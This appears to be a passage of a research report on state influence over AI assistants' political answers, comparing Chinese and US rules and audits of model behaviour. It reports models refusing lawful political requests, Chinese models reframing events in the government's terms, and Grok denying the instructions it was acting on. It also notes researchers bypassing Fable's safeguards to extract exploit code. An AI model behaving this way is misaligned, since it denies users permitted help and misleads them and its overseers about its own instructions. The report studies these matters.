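Those answers still have to avoid the 31 risks. For example, if a model is asked "How does China choose its president?", a refusal counts against it, but describing the vote in the legislature as a formality might count as harming the national image. Reciting the constitutional procedure avoids both problems, so the easiest solution is to train the model to give the official account. The standard rewards companies for doing this, though it does not require it. It also treats conformity with "mainstream perception"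 as part of accuracy, which further encourages models to give the official account.

The effect is probably strongest for moderately sensitive questions. The standard includes no sample questions, so an assessor can put the most awkward ones in the bank of questions the model should refuse and fill the other bank with easy ones. A later section covers audits of how often Chinese models actually refuse. The limit on refusals also has an innocent purpose, since an assistant that refuses harmless questions about geography is a bad product.

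### Many providers under one authority

Providers file a service with the national regulator. If an app only calls a model already on file, they register it with a local office instead. The number of approved services has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services and 435 registered apps at the end of 2025. The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 services and 955 apps by October 31, 2026. Each app must display the name and the filing or registration number of the model it uses.

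In Besley and Prat's model, having many media outlets protects the public only if the government has to buy each one's silence. In China, all the providers need acceptance from the same authority, and any provider that offends it can lose its service. The 955 apps add less protection than their number suggests, because they take their answers from models that have already gone through the procedure. The number of competing assistants is therefore poor evidence that users have independent sources.

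The number of new services makes supervision harder. The regulator accepted 133 in September and October 2026, more than two a day. Officials can hardly examine each one closely at that rate, so they presumably rely on the companies' own assessments.

Chinese regulators can act across the whole market at once. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a July 2026 rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to pull their AI companion apps. Only one of the 133 services filed in September and October offered such human-like interaction. The episode shows how quickly rival companies will withdraw a popular product when the rules change, although it did not concern political answers.

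### What is known about compliance

The legal texts set out companies' duties and officials' powers over them, but are much weaker evidence of what companies actually do. A commercial catalogue lists the national standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), as recommended, not mandatory. The standard's introduction ties it to filing and registration, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it anyway. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models often.

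Official reports provide only partial evidence of how the rules are enforced. In September 2026, Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported that officials and platforms had removed more than 5.61 million items in a national clean-up of AI content and acted against some 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The report says that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, four of the best-known Chinese assistants, vet their training text and strictly limit forbidden output. It also says that phone makers' app stores test apps already on sale, which gives the state another way to stop a service.

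These are the regulator's own figures, and most of them seem to concern posts on social media. The cases Xinhua describes involve fake disaster footage, impersonation, sexual content and mangled versions of classic novels. None involves an assistant that gave a forbidden political answer. Such answers may be rare because the tests work, or officials may prefer not to publicise them.

### Keeping foreign assistants out

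The Measures apply to anyone who serves the public in mainland China, wherever the company is based. If a foreign service does not comply, Article 20 directs the national regulator to have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, in practice by blocking it. A foreign brand can enter the market by getting approval. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple's AI features had completed filing for iPads and laptops.

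Some restrictions on Chinese users' access to foreign assistants come from the American side. Anthropic does not allow users in China, and *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes its efforts to detect them. Those efforts followed reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. The Chinese and American restrictions have different motives, but both make it harder for a Chinese user to check a domestic assistant against a foreign one.

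A grey market has grown up around both. An operator buys or registers ChatGPT and Claude accounts in bulk, relays questions and answers through a server abroad, and sells access in China for much less than the official price. China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) quotes one operator who put the start-up cost at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan. The size of the trade is uncertain. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) gives 80,000 servers in its headline but more than 10,800 in its summary.

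Chinese authorities moved against these relay services in 2026. In May, an operator in Shanghai announced that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models. On June 8 the Ministry of State Security issued a public warning, which CCTV News carried in full in *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (2026). *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) covered the warning for the *South China Morning Post*. The ministry said some relays keep and sell users' data, plant malicious code or send data abroad without the required assessment. It advised people to use authorised platforms and gave a hotline for reporting suspected threats to national security.

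By August, people in the trade guessed that 60 to 70% of the relay sites that users could find by searching had disappeared within three months, according to TMTPost's *AI中转站的生死一梦*. But sites often return under new addresses, and Markovic was still reporting thousands of relay servers in late September. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* described a Beijing office building where, by one occupant's account, six of about 30 tenants were selling access to Claude.

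The ministry's complaints were about data and fraud, and some were well founded. China Newsweek reports that a research group tested more than 400 relays and found nine that injected malicious code. The ministry mentioned that relays let people get around limits on network access, but it listed this among their attractions. The crackdown should therefore not be read simply as censorship, though whatever the motive, closing relays also removes a way to get answers that no Chinese authority has tested.

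Relays were never a very good check on approved assistants. Many buyers are programmers, students and small businesses looking for cheap computing, and they may rarely ask about politics. Some operators also secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise, so a user who thinks Claude has confirmed a domestic assistant's answer may have asked a different model, possibly another Chinese one.

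### National models elsewhere

Other governments have taken a more direct route and built or favoured a national model. Russia has Sberbank's GigaChat, and Ball and Hackemann cite reports from Vietnam, Iran and elsewhere that suggest others. A state that owns the developer has less need for a question bank or a public register. This leaves outsiders with less to examine, because an owner's instructions need not appear in any published rule.

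China can approve hundreds of assistants because it has an industry that builds them. A smaller country could get a national assistant quickly by retraining an open-weight model, but the assistant might keep any slant the original developer had put in. A national assistant also has little influence if people prefer ChatGPT, so a government that wanted to use one to shape opinion would probably have to block foreign rivals or put its own assistant into schools and offices.

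## United States rules on political content and release of AI models

The United States has nothing like China's list of forbidden political answers, and a company can offer the public an assistant that criticises the president without filing it with anybody. But the federal government sets political conditions on the AI models it buys, and since June 2026 officials have influenced when some of the most capable models reach the public. To create something like the Chinese system, officials would have to make release depend on political content.

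### Neutrality as a condition of federal purchases

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

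Most people would probably want an assistant to meet both principles, but they would disagree about what counts as a dogma. The only example the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose a federal employee asks why banks reject more Black applicants for mortgages. An assistant that cites research on discrimination might satisfy the first principle and breach the second. The order has no test to settle this, whereas the Chinese standard at least specifies sample sizes and pass marks.

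Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into purchasing instructions that December. His memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI", which makes the written rule more even-handed but also vaguer.

Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guides for users, and a way to report answers that breach the principles. Large AI companies already publish most of this. An agency that wants more can also ask about:

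- the system prompt, especially how it tells the model to handle contested or incomplete information;
- training that affects factual accuracy, and the kinds of output that filters block;
- the results of tests for political bias;
- training that took place abroad, and any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules.

An honest answer to the last of these would show whether a developer had retrained a model to pass China's tests. The memorandum tells agencies to avoid asking for a model's weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable, so vendors usually don't have to disclose them.

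Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to write these requirements into their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report violations. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

These rules apply only to federal purchases. Under Executive Order 14319, the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market. The rules could still affect the public indirectly if a company changed the model it offers everyone to satisfy its federal customers. A company could avoid this cheaply by giving agencies a different system prompt, but maintaining a separately trained model would cost much more.

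The disclosures could also help people detect slant, but vendors give them to the agency, and the memorandum does not require the agency to publish them.

### A state attorney general and the ranking of presidents

Officials can also pressure companies that don't sell to them. In July 2025, about two weeks before Trump signed the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He objected that some chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might break Missouri's consumer-protection law and demanded internal records about how the companies shape what their chatbots say. Microsoft received a letter even though its assistant, Copilot, had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

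A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so Missouri would probably have struggled to prove in court that the ranking deceived consumers. But a company has to pay lawyers and search its records even if it would win. It can avoid the next letter cheaply by training its assistant to refuse to rank presidents. Users would see only a cautious refusal and could not tell that an official's complaint had prompted it. In this case critics could at least respond, because Bailey announced the letters publicly.

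### From a voluntary review to export controls

The government's influence over release began with concern about hacking. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the developers and the government would choose together. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

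The order provides that nothing in its section on model releases authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, but this doesn't stop officials from restricting a model under another law. A separate clause denies companies any right to enforce the order in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It also warns that participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data. Such questions would be reasonable in a security review, but the answers would also help an official who wanted to influence a model's politics.

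Anthropic released two new models on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar foreigners from both, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

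Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several older and less capable models could do the same. If so, the Amazon report was a poor reason to single out Fable. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government may have had other evidence that it did not share.

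On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30, after 18 days, the Commerce Department wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos or Fable, according to a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was back online for the public on July 1.

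By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to expand the government's early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for their research.

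Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with a voluntary system. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

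On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies had access and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. But chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. If Altman's description is right, officials could veto individual customers. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. News of the government's "green light" came on July 8, and OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI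 releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

### A framework the public cannot read

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies reviewed it at the White House. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported that officials would disclose the details only to the companies that attended. Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask how it evaluates models and what justified the controls on Anthropic. The same report quotes Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who called the arrangement a "soft compliance system" and thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model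 is a security risk.

The review does not cover open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This limits how much officials could do with the review. If reviewed assistants' answers started to lean towards the government, people could compare them with answers from models that no American official had reviewed. However, many of the best open-weight models are Chinese and may have their own slant.

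By September, groups on both the left and the right were asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, since open-source developers were largely left out. Smaller firms may end up building closed models without knowing what the reviewers want.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a separate accord. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire independent auditors to check them, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. According to the text, Congress might later turn these steps into law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally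 binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Trump also signed an executive order that day making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

None of this replaced the August framework, which was still unpublished on October 13. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or exactly who had access to it.

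### Have political answers affected any release?

No public evidence links any of these release decisions to the political content of a model's answers.

Most of the public evidence fits the administration's stated reason, cybersecurity. The June order sets its threshold by hacking ability, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the whole order as a way to strengthen cyber defence. The only change to Fable that Anthropic described was a filter for cyber requests. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI also had to delay its model over cybersecurity, so the restrictions were not limited to a company already in dispute with the government.

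The Center for American Progress gives the other reading, that the government has created a de facto licence it could use for political ends. The Lawfare article also describes de facto licensing, but Adam Conner wrote both, so they count as one opinion. Conner's case that a de facto licence exists is fairly strong. Officials removed one company's product, and two weeks later another company accepted limits that it openly disliked. Bove mentions a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the export controls, the government asked first and compelled the company when it refused.

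The case for political misuse is much weaker. It depends on the administration's record of retaliating against opponents, including its fight with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and on the secrecy of the process. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. One of the article's hypothetical examples involves access rather than slant, in that officials could give the Republican National Committee a new model early as a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the Democrats.

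The lack of evidence of a political demand is only mildly reassuring, because the places where one would appear are mostly secret. The government's test is classified, the framework is unpublished, and much of the negotiation took place in private. In context, Lutnick's remark that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests probably referred to security, but it is vague enough to include more than that.

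Researchers could look for indirect evidence of a political condition. Fable was available for three days before the controls and has been available again since July 1, so anyone who saved its answers to political questions in June could ask the same questions again and compare. A consistent shift towards the administration's views would be suspicious but not proof, since companies adjust their models for many reasons. Unchanged answers would count against a political condition in this case.

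The two levers could work together without anyone making an explicit demand. As in the earlier example of a provider that might lose its licence, a company has far more to lose from a restriction than from changing a few answers. In an invented example, an 18-day suspension would cost the company $90 million, and softening its answers about the president would cost $500,000. Softening them would be worth the money if it cut the chance of a suspension by as little as 0.6 percentage points (0.5/90). The company could even learn from Executive Order 14319 which answers are likely to annoy officials.

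Companies may not be so timid. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly criticised the government's process while waiting for permission to release their models. A company that altered its political answers would also risk a leak by its own staff. The officials who run the security review are mostly not the ones who buy software, so someone would have to coordinate the two groups.

### Constitutional limits on pressure over speech

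The First Amendment restricts government control of speech, including officials' threats against private companies to suppress other people's speech. The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida, New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the gun-rights group. The group alleged that Vullo also met privately with the insurer Lloyd's and offered to go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if proven, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but they may not use their regulatory power to coerce a company into punishing or suppressing views they dislike. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone and authority, whether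 the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

An official who offered to clear a model sooner if it stopped ranking the president last would be doing something very similar. Bailey's letters are harder to judge. He had the power to enforce the law and mentioned possible violations, but attorneys general also have legitimate reasons to ask companies for information.

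Federal purchasing is different because the government can generally choose what it buys. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that the government could not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it funds. By analogy, agencies can probably require neutral answers from the model they buy, but not from the assistant the company offers everyone else.

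The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether an AI assistant's answers are protected speech. In 2024 it treated a social media platform's selection of other people's posts as expression, which would help an AI company argue that its choices about how its model answers are protected too. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's output was speech.

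Even a clear violation can be hard to challenge in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts, mostly about COVID-19. They had obtained a large number of emails between officials and the companies. The Court ruled against them six to three without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The platforms had often chosen to remove similar posts themselves, and the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused the removals that hurt them or was likely to cause more. The Court also rejected the argument that they could sue simply because they wanted to hear what others said. A year later, Missouri's attorney general wrote to AI companies about their chatbots' answers.

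Users of an assistant would find it even harder to sue than people whose posts disappear, because they may never find out that the assistant left out a fact. Users who did notice would still have to show that an official caused the omission, which could also result from training data, the company's own caution or chance. They would have no emails to use as evidence if the official had made the request by telephone. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, points to another Lawfare analysis of the June order, "AI Governance by Phone Call".

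The company would have a much better case, since it would know what officials had asked for. But it would have to sue the government that reviews its next model, and a lawsuit can take years, and a new model may be out of date in months. Winning might not bring much compensation. After the Supreme Court's decision, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time. A company could therefore reasonably decide to change a few answers and say nothing.

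## Observed censorship and slant in assistants now in use

Researchers mostly learn what assistants tell people about politics through audits, in which they ask several models the same questions and compare the answers. In these audits, Chinese models refuse many more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, and some give the government's account instead of refusing. Some American models also criticise democratic leaders more readily than they do rulers who punish criticism, although nobody has found that a state ordered this.

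### Refusals and errors in Chinese models

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each question in up to 100 separate conversations because the same question can get different answers.

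When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models' rates do not breach their national standard's 5% limit on refusals, because Pan and Xu chose far more sensitive questions than a company would choose for its own test.

The answers also contained errors. One response described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, to a question about internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet according to law but didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Pan and Xu counted a response as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key points of the correct answer. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses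 were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the GPT models. But BaiChuan, which refused most often, was at about 8%, no worse than the American models. The evidence of a national difference is therefore much stronger for refusals than for errors.

Seven of these nine models date from 2023 and are now very old. The other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, date from the 2025 round of tests.

### Company decisions and censored training text

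A Chinese model might refuse a question because its developer trained it to, or because censors had already removed the relevant facts from its training text. Pan and Xu tried to separate these explanations by also asking the questions in English. If missing Chinese text were the main cause, the models should refuse much less often in English. They did refuse less often, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

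Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that the Chinese search engine Baidu covers openly. Chinese models refused far fewer of these. This counts against the idea that they refuse because of weak technology or general caution.

It doesn't rule out censored text, since censors specifically remove text about sensitive topics. The comparison with English is more useful but imperfect, because models can use in one language what they learned in another, and a Chinese company may filter the English documents it trains on, which would itself be a company decision. Pan and Xu's method also counts "I do not know" as a refusal, so some of the refusals may reflect real ignorance.

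Pan and Xu quote better evidence of deliberate action from an official report on a 2025 clean-up campaign in Beijing. The report credits 360 and another company with improving their blocking of politically sensitive content. At least some companies therefore intervene on purpose, but it remains unclear how much of a 36% or 60% refusal rate such intervention explains.

### The same request about different countries

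*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tests much newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The researchers wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had one version set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place, and only the names of the cities and the government differed. A model that was simply cautious about politics should treat all three versions alike.

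The four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but sent the user to official channels when the same request was about Chinese cities. A general tendency to refuse can't explain this difference, since the model and the request were the same. The test can't show whether the model learned to treat the cities differently from its developer or from its training text.

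The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion. Even when the request supported the government, refusals rose from 24% for opinions to 54% for organising. When it opposed the government, they rose from 42% to 66%. The difference was only about 8 percentage points for requests unrelated to politics. These results fit Kuran's theory that a government has more to fear from people learning about one another than from criticism.

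The models did not follow that theory closely, however, since they still refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody. Three of the four classified the requests when asked, and they correctly labelled 95% of the purely critical ones as not involving mobilisation, so they could usually tell the difference. Developers may prefer models that refuse too much because the penalty for refusing too little is greater.

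When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap in explicit refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy fell from about 62 points to 20, partly because the models deflected more often, for example by recommending official channels without refusing. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, though the scoring of the Chinese answers is preliminary. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore miss more in Chinese, the language most users of these models speak, than in English.

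### Filters around the model

Pan and Xu queried the models through interfaces for software developers, which may not have the same filters as the apps most people use. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), tested the public websites of five Chinese services instead. In March 2025 they asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, a total of 240, and repeated each one five times with web search on.

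Researchers found filters at three stages. A service can reject the question at the start, stop after searching the web, or begin an answer and then withdraw it.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu's chat service | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

All five companies work under the same national rules, which evidently leave them a lot of room to choose their methods. The researchers counted only blocking by separate software, not refusals by the model itself, so Doubao's low figure does not mean that it answers freely. In the later test, Doubao was one of the four Chinese models that together refused 86% of requests about China.

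The services were very consistent in rejecting questions at the start. Four of them rejected "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" every time in both forms of Chinese. They withdrew answers erratically, because withdrawal depends on what the model happens to write. In 349 cases a service withdrew its answer to a question at least once, but it did so on all five attempts in only 29 of them. DeepSeek often withdrew its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because the answer included Xi Jinping's name. Someone who tried a question only once could easily be wrong about whether a service censors it.

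### From refusal to reframing

Users can tell from a refusal that the assistant has withheld something, and they can look elsewhere. They have no obvious reason to do so when the assistant reframes the topic and gives a fluent answer that presents the government's version of events.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open-weight models that can describe pictures, seven of them Chinese, for reframing. They used 200 images related to sensitive topics such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests, and for some subjects they also asked about the person or event by name, without a picture. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of the 21,708 responses was a refusal and, separately, whether it advanced the government's narrative. Some responses described a column of tanks in Beijing as a "military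 parade" or a detention facility as a vocational training centre.

The most striking result concerns four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Model | Release | Refusals | Responses with the government's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

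Anyone who counted only refusals would think Qwen had become more open. The Chinese standard's limit on refusals gives companies a reason to make this change, but the study can't show that the standard caused it.

Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the increase across them narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models also differ in size and design. The last model's typical answer is about four times as long as the first's. Longer answers have more room for official phrases, which may explain part of the increase.

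Reframing is also harder to identify than refusal. When three human experts labelled the same 200 responses, their agreement was 0.97 for refusals but only 0.39 for the government's framing, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Claude missed more than half of the cases that a majority of the experts identified, so the true rates may be higher than the table shows.

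Across all the tests, Chinese models used the government's framing in 12.9% of responses and the two Western models in 4.0%. The size of this gap depends on the judge: the Chinese models' rate was 3.2 times as high when Claude judged the responses, but only 1.6 times as high when GPT-5.5 judged the same ones. The effect of language is more certain. Asking in Chinese rather than English roughly tripled the overall rate and raised it in every model, including the Western ones, which suggests that some of the slant does not depend on where the developer is based. Fortune (2026) mentions a similar finding for GPT-4o and Claude Opus from the *Nature* study of training data.

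### Leaders who punish criticism

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examines whether models treat governments differently depending on how those governments treat their critics. The Board, an independent body funded through a trust set up by Meta, rules on what Meta's platforms may remove. In March 2026 it tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

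Researchers made seven requests in English, from Australia. They asked for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, a justification of violence and a limerick about violence. The targets were leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that generally don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). With repeats, this produced 13,524 usable responses.

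The models refused 34% of the flyers and ordinary limericks about places that punish criticism, and 14% of those about the other places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16% respectively, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 30% and 0%, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. The Board's figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models are less reliable, because its text and its breakdown for Taiwan contradict each other, apparently because labels were swapped.

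*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* supports the general finding. The four American models it tested refused 23% of the political requests about China and almost none of the same requests about other places.

Nobody has found a government order that would explain this. The models ran mostly on American servers, and Thai law does not stop someone in Australia from mocking the Thai king. The Board could not determine the cause but suggests training data, later training and companies' worries about liability as possible causes. A model can learn from ordinary documents that insulting the king is a crime in Thailand. If its developer has also trained it not to put users in danger, it may refuse to write the insult even though neither the developer nor the Thai government asked for this. Gemini 3 Pro refused to produce one flyer on the ground that it could not violate *lèse-majesté* laws, which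 punish insults to a monarch.

A model's own explanation for a refusal is weak evidence of the actual cause. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, and its explanation was that it would refuse for any political figure in any country. But it made flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III on every attempt.

Some of this caution is reasonable. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, so it was sensible for a model to respond as if the user were there and might go to prison. The Board warns that models might fail people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate against the Chinese government, but it did not test a request that placed the user in Australia. The danger was less obvious with the limerick, and most models refused it less often than the flyer.

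Even so, the caution helps the governments that treat their critics worst. A government that imprisons people for a poem gets more protection than one that tolerates the poem, even from models it neither owns nor regulates. When the models gave an opinion, they were less likely to recommend supporting repressive governments than freer ones, but more likely to answer that there was no good reason to protest against them. Of those answers, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the freer countries.

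All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about Chinese leaders and institutions were favourable. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable in 84% of its answers about China but only 2% of those about Turkey, so protecting the user's safety is unlikely to fully explain the favourable answers about China.

Unintended slant may need a different remedy from deliberate slant, because a rule against deliberate distortion would presumably not cover refusals that nobody planned. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement against companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls concern about such training speculative, but calls the Board's finding a real problem.

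### Changes that Grok's owner made

Grok's answers changed several times in 2025 because of decisions inside xAI, though the company blamed unauthorised employees for two of the changes.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt, which xAI had left open to inspection, told it to ignore any source that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee for making the change without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced the behaviour once, but Grok was naming Trump again by the morning of Sunday, February 23. Babuschkin said that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. It is unclear how long the instruction had been there.

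The May change, which produced the "white genocide" replies, began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 by xAI's account and lasted a few hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that someone then deleted many of the replies, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before blaming an unauthorised modification. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that CNBC asked Grok during the problem whether it had instructions to promote the idea, and Grok denied it. Users evidently can't rely on an assistant's account of its own instructions.

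xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without a review. Babuschkin's account of February had already revealed the lack of such a check, so the company had left the problem unfixed for almost three months.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. In an apology on July 12, the company said a software update, active for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

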